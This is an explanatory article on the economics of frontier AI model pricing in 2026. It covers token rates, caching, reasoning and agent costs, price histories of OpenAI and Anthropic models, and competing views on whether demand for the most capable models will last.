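# The economics of frontier AI pricing: what the most capable models cost, who pays for heavy use, and whether demand will last

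## How the use of an AI model is priced

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and writes text in reply. The companies that build the most capable ones, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sell the use of them to software developers, businesses and the public. Each company offers a range of models at different prices, topped by its most capable and most expensive general model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable. The next model down costs much less. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 costs twice as much per unit of text as Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6.2 Astra costs four times as much as GPT-6.2 Sol. The industry calls the most capable models on sale frontier models. Whether customers will keep paying the premium for them depends partly on what the work really costs, which is hard to tell from a price list.

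### Tokens and rates

Companies charge for the use of AI models by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word, and quote prices per million tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates that a 10-kilobyte web page comes to about 2,500 tokens and a 500-kilobyte research paper to about 125,000, or roughly four characters per token. Software normally reaches a model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. For each request, the seller counts the tokens of each kind, multiplies each count by the rate for that kind and adds the results.

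OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's price card, has four such rates, which date from its launch in September 2026:

- **Input**, the text the model reads: $10 per million tokens.
- **Cached input**, text the model has already processed and reads again: $1.
- **Cache writes**, input that the model processes and also stores for reuse: $12.50.
- **Output**, the text the model writes: $50.

If a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, the input and cache rates double for the whole request and the output rate rises by half. Tools cost extra. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge $10 per 1,000 web searches, and the text a search returns also counts as input. OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with list prices of $8 for input and $40 for output.

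### Why output costs more than input

A model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which a chip has to fetch from memory before it can process any text. When the model reads a prompt, it processes all the tokens in one parallel pass, so each weight the chip fetches is used for thousands of tokens. When the model writes, each new token depends on the one before it, so the chip has to fetch all the weights and run the whole model again for every token. According to *The Cost of Context* (2026), reading keeps the chip's arithmetic units fully busy, but during writing the chip spends most of its time loading weights and stored context.

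Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, put this into a formula. For a model on a single chip with short prompts, the time to write one token for each of *b* users at once is

time per token = max( *p* × *N* / *B* , 2 × *N* × *b* / *C* )

where *N* is the number of weights, *p* the bytes each one takes up, *B* the bytes the chip can fetch per second and *C* the arithmetic operations it can do per second. The left-hand term is the time for fetching and the right-hand term the time for arithmetic. The two overlap, so the slower one sets the pace.

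By Erdil's figures, Nvidia's H100 chip does 10^15 operations and fetches 3.3 terabytes per second, and a small model has 8 billion weights of two bytes each. Fetching the weights takes 4.8 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.016 milliseconds. A chip writing for a single user therefore calculates for about one three-hundredth of the time and spends the rest waiting for weights. It could read a prompt of 1,000 tokens in 16 milliseconds but would need nearly five seconds to write 1,000 tokens.

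Providers close much of this gap by generating text for many users at once. The chip fetches the model's weights once for the whole group, which *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares to one warehouse trip that fills many orders. On the figures above, about 300 users would keep the chip fully busy. At Erdil's rental price of $2 an hour, a million written tokens would then cost about one cent, against $2.70 for a lone user. These figures assume ideal speeds and a small model. Sharing is also limited because each conversation has its own stored context, which the chip rereads for every token it writes. In long conversations, this context can become larger than the weights, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

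The SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that, when serving a large open-source model, each machine with eight H100s processed 52,300 input tokens or generated 22,300 output tokens per second. An output token therefore took about 2.3 times as much machine time as an input token, while Astra charges five times as much for output. The ratio will differ for other models and hardware, but the hardware seems to explain why output is priced higher better than it explains the exact size of the gap. Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for input on every model it lists, which looks more like a pricing convention than a measurement of cost.

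### Caching

A model computes intermediate values for each token, called key-value states, and uses them to process later tokens. Prompt caching stores these values for a while. If another request begins with exactly the same text, the model reuses them and processes only the rest. According to OpenAI's guide to the feature, the match must be unbroken from the first token. If a timestamp at the start of a prompt changes, or a summary replaces the early part of a conversation, the model must process everything after that point as new text.

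On GPT-6 Astra, a cache write costs 1.25 times the input rate and lasts at least 30 minutes; customers can also pay 2.5 times the input rate for 12 hours. The write rate replaces the ordinary input rate, and each later read costs a tenth of the input rate. If ten requests share a long opening, the opening costs 1.25 + 9 × 0.1 = 2.15 times its ordinary price with the 30-minute option, compared with 10 times without caching. Even a single reuse saves money, since the total is 1.35 times the ordinary price instead of 2 times. When OpenAI first offered a caching discount, on GPT-4o and its contemporaries, cached reads cost half the input rate. Anthropic now charges a fortieth of the input rate for a cached read on Claude Fable 5.2.

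Rereading still costs the provider money, because the AI model has to read all the saved values to process each new token. In *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026) modelled a typical coding request with about 153,000 cached tokens. They estimated that reading the saved values for those tokens uses 3.7 watt-hours, and that processing the tokens afresh would add another 9.3. By that estimate, caching saves around 70% of the energy, less than the 90% it takes off the price. The figure is rough, because they had not checked their energy model against metered energy on prompts of that length.

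### Reasoning tokens and agents

Most frontier models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and the tokens they produce in doing so are called reasoning tokens. OpenAI does not show these tokens to its API customers but bills them as output, and it warns that one response may use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands. If Astra produces 10,000 reasoning tokens and then a 500-token answer, the customer pays 52.5 cents, of which 2.5 cents is for the answer. If a customer caps the length of a response and the model reaches the cap while still reasoning, the customer pays but gets no answer. IntuitionLabs (2026) compared four large providers and found that all of them charge for reasoning at the output rate.

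Customers can partly control what they pay through an effort setting, which on Astra runs from "low" to "max". The setting changes how many tokens the model uses but not the price per token. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reported that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task at high effort and $44.70 at maximum on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a model's code is good enough to merge into a real project. The model also scored lower at maximum effort than at the setting just below it.

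Agents raise the bill mainly by increasing the amount of input. An agent is a model that works through many steps with tools, such as opening a file, running a test and using the result to choose the next step. At each step, the software sends the model the whole history of the task again. If every step adds about 10,500 tokens, the history reaches 200,000 tokens after 19 steps, but the model has processed 2 million input tokens in total, 1.8 million of them repeated from earlier steps. Total input grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

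In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the token use of agents running on eight models, giving each 500 real software faults four times. An agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code and about 3,500 times as many as a single-step reasoning problem. For one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, they also broke down the cost by phase of the work. Cached reads were the largest expense in every phase, although Anthropic's list price per token for that model is 50 times as high for output as for cached reads.

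Everyday use looks even more skewed toward input. Vartziotis and colleagues traced 993 million tokens from ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Cached reads made up 94.8% of the tokens and output under 0.4%, so the model reread about 260 tokens for each one it wrote. The cached text read at each turn grew from 70,000 tokens in the first tenth of a session to 372,000 in the last. One engineer is a small sample, but the pattern held across all six of the engineer's projects.

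Such bills are hard to predict. Bai and colleagues found that some runs of a task used up to 30 times as many tokens as other runs of the same task. When they asked the models to estimate their own usage beforehand, the estimates correlated only weakly to moderately with actual usage and were mostly too low. A 30-fold difference is extreme; in the same experiments, the most expensive of four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) measured a spread of only 1.34 times across repeated runs of identical instructions. Trimming tokens does not always lower the bill either. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment that removed 38.4% of the text that tools returned to an agent. The bill rose by 6.8% because the agent took extra turns to find out what was missing and read it again.

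### One bill in full

The 19-step task above makes a convenient example. Suppose Astra also writes 40,000 tokens along the way, reasoning included. At the launch prices, and leaving out cache-write charges, the customer pays $5.80:

| Charge | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 200,000 | $10 | $2.00 |
| Cached input | 1,800,000 | $1 | $1.80 |
| Output | 40,000 | $50 | $2.00 |
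| **Total** | **2,040,000** | | **$5.80** |

If the software stores all the fresh input for reuse, that input costs $2.50 and the total is $6.30. Without caching, the customer would pay the full rate on 2 million input tokens, and the bill would be $22.

Output accounts for about a third of the $5.80, so the output price, which headlines tend to quote, is a poor guide to the total. Halving the output would save the customer only $1.00. Output's share can be even smaller in longer sessions. The ten weeks of work that Vartziotis and colleagues traced would cost about $1,730 at Astra's launch rates, before any surcharge for long prompts. Output would make up a tenth of that cost and cached reads more than half.

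Models with the same input and output prices can differ in what they charge for cached reads. Claude Fable 5.1, like Astra, cost $10 for input and $50 for output in September 2026, but Anthropic charged $0.25 for cached input while OpenAI charged $1. With the same token counts, the example task would have cost $4.45 on Fable, though in practice two models rarely use the same number of tokens for a task. For Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI cut the input and output rates by 20% and the cached rate by 60%, to $0.40, which lowers the cost of the example task by 32%, to $3.92.

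### Paying for speed, and being paid to wait

OpenAI sold Astra at several speeds from the start. Its Batch and Flex options halved the price for customers who could wait for results, which would reduce the bill in the example to $2.90. Fast mode doubled every rate, which would raise the bill to $11.60. A later OpenAI price list added an Ultrafast mode at six times the standard rates, or $300 per million output tokens. Anthropic similarly charges half price for batches and double for a fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly.

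Generating text faster for one user costs more because the provider has to spread the model over more chips, which then spend more of their time passing results to one another. In a simplified version of Erdil's model, the fastest possible service costs about three times as much per token as the cheapest. Requests that can wait cost less to serve because the provider can hold them until it has spare chips or enough other requests to fill a batch.

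The speed customers get for their money varies. OpenRouter's *GPT-6 Astra*, a page on a marketplace that resells access to many companies' models, showed Astra generating a median of 35 tokens per second in OpenAI's standard service and 65 in Fast mode, so double the price bought slightly less than double the speed. The half-price Flex service was faster than standard, at 48 tokens per second. Customers on a cheaper tier give up priority, but this may not slow their requests when demand is low.

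Batch discounts suit work that splits into independent pieces, such as classifying a million documents. They suit agents poorly, because each step needs the result of the previous one. Anthropic does not offer its batch discount on the agent sessions it hosts. OpenAI is phasing out Flex and now discounts background requests on GPT-6.2 Astra by 30% if they can wait two hours and by 40% if they can wait eight.

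Both companies also negotiate private discounts with large customers, and neither publishes how large the discounts are. These discounts, along with caching and the use of cheaper models for easier work, bring the effective price, which is the average customers pay per million tokens, below the list price. OpenRouter notes that its customers often pay well below the posted price.

### Subscriptions

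The other way to buy is a flat monthly fee, which is how individuals pay for ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat application, and Anthropic's Claude. Subscribers pay nothing extra for a long answer, but the seller limits how much they can use. *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Sol* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI included Astra in its paid ChatGPT plans at launch, within subscribers' existing allowances. Fable 5.2 likewise came with paid Claude plans. On eligible plans, OpenAI deducts from the allowance at 2.5 times the normal rate in Fast mode and eight times in Ultrafast.

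If an agent goes off track during a long session, a customer who pays by the token bears the whole cost, whereas under a flat fee the seller bears it up to the limit of the plan. Bai and colleagues argue that subscriptions worked for chat because a typical user uses a predictable, bounded number of tokens, and that agents break this assumption because even a simple problem can use up a large budget. They expect charging by use to remain the most practical option until someone can forecast the cost of a task.

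Some business contracts combine the two. Under certain ChatGPT Enterprise agreements, employees use the same applications as subscribers, but the company pays by the token, at $10, $1 and $50 for Astra before any discount. OpenAI does not charge for cache writes in Codex, its coding agent, so the example task would cost exactly $5.80 there.

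## What the most capable models have cost, from GPT-4 to late 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. Its GPT-6.2 Astra, launched in November 2026, costs $8 and $40, a modest fall for almost four years of a fast-moving technology. But work of the standard GPT-4 could manage now costs a tiny fraction of the original price. A claim that AI is getting cheaper therefore means little unless it is clear whether it refers to the best model on sale or to a fixed level of ability.

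### The best model on sale

Standard list prices for text, in dollars per million tokens:

| Date | Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $30 | $60 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | $15 | $75 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | $5 | $15 |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o, updated version | $2.50 | $10 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | $75 | $150 |
| March 2025 | o1-pro | $150 | $600 |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | $15 | $75 |
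| August 2025 | GPT-5 | $1.25 | $10 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $5 | $25 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | $1.75 | $14 |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 (Chinese, open-weight) | $0.28 | $0.42 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | $15 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (restricted access) | $25 | $125 |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 | $30 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $50 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | $5 | $25 |
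| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, promotional price | $4 | $20 |
| By early September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 |
| By early October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 |

OpenAI's prices fell steeply at first. GPT-4o cost a sixth as much as GPT-4 for input and a quarter as much for output, and an updated version three months later was cheaper still. But in early 2025, OpenAI released two models priced far above anything else on the market. One, GPT-4.5, was its largest chat model yet, and OpenAI withdrew it from the API less than five months after launch. The other, o1-pro, was a version of the reasoning model o1 that used more computation on each answer. Its output cost 15 times as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's does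 now.

GPT-5 lowered OpenAI's flagship price to $1.25 for input and $10 for output, and OpenAI has mostly raised it since. In March 2026, the rate-tracking site UsagePricing listed GPT-5.2 at a higher price than GPT-5, and GPT-5.4 at a higher price still. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 and $30 in June, according to a launch announcement that Willison quotes. When Astra arrived in September, OpenAI's best model cost eight times as much for input and five times as much for output as GPT-5 had 13 months earlier.

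Anthropic's Opus models were the top of its range for two years, at $15 and $75. Anthropic cut both prices by two-thirds with Opus 4.5, and eesel's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* notes that the new rate lasted through Opus 5. Anthropic also added a more expensive class above Opus, starting with Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected partners. The community site claudefa.st gives the Mythos Preview price as $25 and $125. This is consistent with The Decoder's report on the launch of Fable 5, in which Anthropic described $10 and $50 as less than half the Mythos Preview price. The input price of Opus fell from $15 to $5 and then $4, while a customer who always moved to the best model on general sale paid $15, then $5, then $10, and now pays $8.

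Whether prices have fallen depends on the starting date. For a customer who buys three input tokens for every output token, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens at launch and GPT-6.2 Astra costs $16, a decline of about a fifth per year. Prices fell at almost the same rate from Claude 3 Opus to Fable 5.2. Since GPT-5, however, the price of OpenAI's best model has more than quadrupled.

Models also use tokens differently now. GPT-4 did no hidden reasoning before it answered, so a 500-token answer cost 3 cents in output. The same answer costs 42 cents on GPT-6.2 Astra if the model first uses 10,000 reasoning tokens, even though the rate per token is a third lower. GPT-4 at its launch price could also handle only about 8,000 tokens at once, far too few for the agent tasks that make up much of today's heavy use.

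Some competing models are hard to place on this scale. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, its most capable model, on October 28 and gave access first to selected cybersecurity defenders. It was still in limited release on November 9, according to Franzen, and most developers who wanted a Gemini 4 model had to use Gemini 4 Argon. Chinese open-weight models are at the low end of the price range. DeepSeek-V3.2's output cost one thirty-third as much as that of GPT-5.2, which came out the same month. DeepSeek's model was less capable, but it gave buyers a much cheaper alternative for work that did not need the best model.

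### A fixed level of ability

Researchers measure how fast an ability gets cheaper by choosing a test score and tracking the lowest price of any model that reaches it. Cottier, Snodin and colleagues (2025) did this for the research institute Epoch AI in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*. They used six benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. They set several score levels on each benchmark, such as GPT-4's score, and fitted an exponential trend to the lowest price at each level.

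The price of reaching a given level of performance on a benchmark fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the level, with a median of 50. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold per year. In data from January 2024 onward alone, the median was 200. The fastest declines were also the most recent, so it is less certain that they will continue.

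Epoch measured the price per token, which can exaggerate the saving. If a new model costs a tenth as much per token but uses five times as many tokens to reach the same score, the work still costs half as much as before. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) instead measured the cost of running a benchmark, which includes any extra tokens. It found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. That is still very fast, but well below Epoch's median, and the difference in method probably explains a good part of the gap.

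Gundlach and colleagues also tried to estimate how much of the decline came from better algorithms rather than cheaper chips or thinner profit margins. They used only open-weight models, because many companies can sell access to the same one and competition keeps margins low. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they were left with an improvement of about threefold per year.

The newest figures come from the companies that sell the models. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) puts the cost per task of GPT-5.6 Luna, its smallest model at the time, at about 6% of what models of similar performance cost a year earlier. That is a 17-fold fall in one year, between the two academic estimates. OpenAI chose the comparison, but its list prices make a large fall plausible. GPT-5 was a frontier model in August 2025, and a year later Luna cost about a sixth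 as much per input token and an eighth as much per output token. If GPT-5 is representative of the older models, lower prices per token account for most of the fall, and the use of fewer tokens accounts for the rest.

The claimed falls in cost are steeper over shorter periods. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports OpenAI figures showing that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The two models launched 75 days apart. At the new prices, the agent task from the previous section would cost about two-thirds of what it did on GPT-6 Astra, so the new model must also have used far fewer tokens to get below one-third. That pace would mean a 200-fold fall over a year, but a single test and a single pair of models can't support such an extrapolation, particularly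 when the seller chose both.

All these estimates are based on benchmarks, and a small model can match a larger one on a benchmark but do worse on messier work. If so, the price of the ability customers care about has fallen more slowly than the price of a given benchmark score. Even the slowest published rate, though, is much faster than the fall in the price of the best model. At a fivefold annual decline, work that costs $50 today would cost $10 in a year and $2 in two years.

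The two trends are compatible because sellers generally charge about the old top price for a more capable new model and offer the old level of ability in a cheaper one. Anthropic launched Opus 5 on July 24, 2026 as a model that came close to Fable 5 at half the price, when Fable 5 was only months old. Customers who pay for the top tier get ability that cheaper models don't yet have, but this evidence suggests that cheaper models soon reach any given level.

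### The price changes of 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in late June in three sizes: Sol at $5 for input and $30 for output, Terra at $2.50 and $15, and Luna at $1 and $6. On July 30 it cut Luna's prices by 80%, to $0.20 and $1.20, and Terra's by 20%, to $2 and $12. It left Sol, the best of the three, at its launch prices.

OpenAI attributed the cuts to efficiency. It reported that Sol, in a process led by people, had rewritten some of the software that runs its models, which helped reduce the cost of serving the model by 20%. Sol's experiments also made token generation over 15% more efficient. Gains of this size could cover the cut to Terra, but Luna's price fell much further, so OpenAI either had other savings or accepted a lower margin. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) pointed to pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models and to customers who had recently become more price-conscious.

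Three weeks later, on August 21, OpenAI cut Sol's input price to $4 and its output price to $20, as Business Standard's *OpenAI cuts developer pricing for GPT-5.6 Sol model by more than 20%* (2026) reported the next day. According to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, the temporary cut would run until at least November 21. OpenAI later extended it to November 30. The promotional price became the standard of comparison for later models.

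With Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept the input and output prices at $10 and $50 but cut the price of cached input by 75%, from $1 to $0.25. Free Press Journal reported that this would lower the cost of typical work by roughly 25% and of work that relied heavily on agents by up to 45%. The cut made cached input cheaper on Anthropic's most expensive general model than on the next one down, Opus 5, where it was still $0.50.

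OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 at the same headline prices as Fable 5.1. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's June prices, Astra cost twice as much for input and 1.7 times as much for output. Many reports said it cost 2.5 times as much as Sol, which was true of all three main rates, but only against Sol's promotional price. At the launch briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued that customers should look at the cost of a finished task rather than the price per token. "Pricing tokens doesn't make any sense," he told reporters, according to CloudZero, which sells software for managing cloud costs.

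Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reported on September 22 that OpenAI had added two smaller models to the GPT-6 family, Sol at $2 and $10 and Luna at $0.10 and $0.50. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026) explains that the 50% cut in the headlines was relative to GPT-5.6's promotional rates. Compared with the launch prices in June, the input price fell 60% for Sol and 90% for Luna. Astra still cost $10 and $50, so it was now five times as expensive as the model below it, up from 2.5 times at launch.

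By October 4 Anthropic was selling Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20, a 20% cut and the first reduction in the Opus rate since Opus 4.5. It also cut cached input from $0.50 to $0.20. Customers who had used Opus since before version 4.7 may have saved less than 20%, because Anthropic changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, with that version. Its June price list says the new tokenizer may produce up to 35% more tokens from the same text. In the worst case, a document that cost $5 to read on Opus 4.6 would have cost $6.75 on Opus 4.7 at the same list price. If Opus 5.5 uses the same tokenizer as Opus 4.7, the document would now cost $5.40, slightly more than on Opus 4.6.

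In November the price competition reached the top tier. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the new model at $8 for input and $40 for output, with cached input at $0.20. When the model was released on November 9, Forlini (2026) noted in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* that it undercut Astra by 20% on input and output and by 80% on cached input. Eight days later OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same input and output prices as Anthropic's model. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, Willison (2026) thought the better news for long agent sessions was the cut in the price of cached input from $1 to $0.40, which was still twice Anthropic's price.

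On November 21, OpenAI still listed the original GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50 alongside the new version, so customers had to switch models to get the lower price. GPT-6.2 Sol stayed at $2 and $10, so the price ratio between OpenAI's two main models fell from five to four. Even so, the bigger price cuts of 2026 were for smaller models. Between June and November, the input price of OpenAI's best model rose from $5 to $8, while the input price of its smallest fell from $1 to 10 cents.

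### The same work at three prices

The changes to cached input had a larger effect than the headline prices suggest. The agent task from the previous section, which cost $5.80 on Astra, would have cost the same on Fable 5, since the two models had the same rates. With identical token counts, and again leaving out cache-write charges, it costs $3.56 on Fable 5.2:

| Charge | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
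|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input, 200,000 tokens | $2.00 | $2.00 | $1.60 |
| Cached input, 1,800,000 tokens | $1.80 | $0.45 | $0.36 |
| Output, 40,000 tokens | $2.00 | $2.00 | $1.60 |
| **Total** | **$5.80** | **$4.45** | **$3.56** |

The bill fell by 39% while the output price fell by 20%. It first fell by 23%, from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, though input and output prices did not change. Cached input accounts for $1.44 of the $2.24 total saving. If the customer also pays to store all the fresh input, the totals are $6.30, $4.95 and $3.96, and the percentage saved is almost the same.

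Anthropic's own estimates for Fable 5.1 follow from similar arithmetic. A 75% cut in one charge lowers the whole bill by 25% if that charge was a third of it, and by 45% if it was 60%. The ten weeks of coding that Vartziotis and colleagues traced fall near the upper end of that range. They would cost $1,730 at Fable 5's rates, which matched Astra's at launch, and about $1,020 on Fable 5.1. On Fable 5.2 they would cost about $820, so this engineer's bill for Anthropic's top model would have fallen by more than half in a few months, while the output price fell only from $50 to $40.

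The lower price of cached input also reduces the premium for choosing Fable 5.2 over Opus 5.5. Fable costs twice as much for input and output, but cached input costs $0.20 on both. The example task costs $1.96 on Opus, so Fable is 1.8 times as expensive for that task, and it would be about 1.6 times as expensive for the engineer's ten weeks of work. OpenAI's premium doesn't shrink in this way, because GPT-6.2 Astra costs four times as much as GPT-6.2 Sol for cached input as well as for input and output. The same task costs $3.92 on Astra and $0.98 on Sol.

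## The main views on whether demand will last

The price of the best model has fallen slowly since 2023, while the price of any fixed level of ability has fallen very sharply. Most people in the debate accept both trends but disagree about what customers will do next. The leading AI labs and many of their backers expect better models to open up new work, so that spending grows with ability (the growth view). Others, several of them in finance, think that most work doesn't need a frontier model, that customers can switch easily, and that competition will drive prices down (the commodity view). A third view is that sellers can charge a high price for each top model for some months, until a cheaper model matches it and they have to offer something better (the ladder view).

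### Better models open up new work

Cutting a model's price doesn't help customers whose work it can't do, such as a complicated software project. Once a better model can do that work, they start spending money on AI where they previously spent none, and they can compare the bill with the cost of employing people. Each improvement therefore adds to the work that customers will pay for, and the most recently added work requires the newest model.

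Thompson (2026) argues in *Frontier Overhangs* that the agents that became practical with Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 were so capable, and used so many tokens, that "we really do need all of the compute that is being built". He had made the same argument six months earlier in Stratechery, his newsletter on technology and business. The argument is plausible because agents use many more tokens than chat, so a customer that switches to them can spend many times more even if the price per token falls by 90%.

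In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, put Anthropic's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 at more than $11.5 billion, nearly 15 times as much as a year earlier. He attributed the growth to customers deploying more agents, which take more steps and use more tokens per task. He thinks Anthropic can withstand falling prices if usage grows faster than prices fall.

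On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its planned stock market listing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this. This warning makes most sense if customers will keep moving to whichever model is most capable.

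The company has also committed to spending on that assumption. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and Rolfes said its commitments run to between 2030 and 2032. Spread evenly over six years, $800 billion would be about $133 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or $67 billion at an annual rate, so revenue would have to double to cover the computing bill alone. These commitments are better evidence of the company's confidence than the optimism in its prospectus, which it wrote to sell shares, because misjudging demand would be costly at this scale.

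OpenAI's Brockman has similarly argued that customers should judge Astra by the cost of a finished task. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has been more willing to accept companies' concern over costs, which he called "the most fair criticism of AI so far", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*. The two positions are compatible, since a customer can get good value from each task and still be alarmed by the total bill.

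Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports Anthropic's claim to investors that customers paid 40% less per task on Opus 5.5 than on Opus 5. Much of this probably came from lower prices. With the same number of tokens, the 19-step agent task from the first section would cost $2.90 at Opus 5's rates and $1.96 at Opus 5.5's, a 32% drop. The rest could come from the model needing fewer tokens or fewer attempts, the kind of saving Brockman had in mind.

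Anthropic's growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter. Mowshowitz thinks this happened because its models had become weaker in practice relative to its rivals'. He says people disliked several versions of Opus, and Astra was impressive. Both sides can use this explanation. If it is right, new spending went to the better model, as the growth view implies. But the slowdown also suggests that a lab's customers will take their new spending elsewhere within a few months, and Rolfes calls Anthropic's revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual".

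Demand for computing power could also keep growing without making the top tier profitable. If customers run ten times as many agents on cheap open-weight models, they will need plenty of chips but may pay Anthropic and OpenAI very little. Thompson originally argued that an agent works well only when its model and its harness, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps, are designed together, so the companies that make both would keep the profits. He has since wavered, partly because he managed to build a harness himself, though with difficulty.

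### Most work doesn't need the best model

Miles Clements, a partner at the venture capital firm Accel, takes the opposing view: "Most people don't need to operate at the frontier." Much of the work businesses give AI is routine, such as answering customers' questions or pulling figures out of invoices. Once a model does this reliably, a more capable one adds little. *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Martindale, 2026) gives the trade-off in its headline as 90% of a flagship model's capability at one-sixth of the cost.

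Accel has a stake in the outcome. It co-led a $2.3 billion funding round for Anysphere, according to 许's article *AI交易裂缝扩大* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Anysphere makes the coding tool Cursor and buys tokens from Anthropic, so it gains when models get cheaper. Clements could still be right, but token buyers have as much reason to talk prices down as labs have to talk them up.

A large distributor that can easily switch between model suppliers has a strong position in any negotiation over price. Microsoft had built a new package of business software around Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, and Thompson had used this as his main example of how much it matters to design model and harness together. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then told him that the arrangement was temporary. Microsoft was moving to "a multi-model harness in which we will rotate through"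 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft itself, as well as open-weight models that customers had adapted.

Some executives expect businesses to switch to cheaper models. Matt Rogers, who runs the household technology company Mill, told Axios that this risk was "existential and, frankly, escalating", and that some open-source models were just as good. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, described tokens as starting to be priced like a commodity such as salt or wheat. Commodity sellers can't charge much more than their competitors, even when demand is high.

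Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, doubts the growth view's premise that demand for computing power has no limit. In Apollo's *Slowing Token Spend Shows Compute Demand Isn’t Unlimited*, he writes that this appetite "may exist only when compute is effectively free". According to 许, Slok thinks the price users will pay for computing power, rather than electricity or physical capacity, will decide whether the data-center boom pays off. That price depends on whether businesses can turn tokens into higher revenue, better profits or real savings. He does not see these benefits at scale yet and leaves open whether they will come. Axios cites a survey that fits this view. The consulting firm Bain asked nearly 1,000 companies about their AI investments, and 40% reported cost savings of less than 10%.

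Ara Kharazian, the lead economist at Ramp, accepts part of this case. Ramp provides corporate cards and bill payment, and analyzes what its customers buy. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, he looked back on the first month of Claude Fable 5, which made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic. He concluded that Fable 5 marked "a new upper bound" on what businesses would spend and that its extra performance was "not worth the price tag". He argued that to win businesses over, the labs would have to offer a model clearly better than Fable 5 while keeping competitors from coming close. He thought this was increasingly out of reach because open models were only a few months behind.

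In an October letter, *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (2026), Kharazian named cheaper and more token-efficient models as a force pushing spending down. A month later, in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), he expected demand for fast, inexpensive models to rise as AI spread beyond software engineering, because they can handle work such as customer service. He also expected SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to put more pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices.

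But Kharazian doesn't fully accept this view, because of two findings in his own data. Businesses buying AI for the first time still chose the big American companies over open models, and frontier models' share of spending rose slightly in October, from 67.7% to 69.5%. The rise is evidence against a rush to the cheapest models, but it doesn't show that customers want the most expensive ones, because his frontier group (Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra) includes models one step below the top tier.

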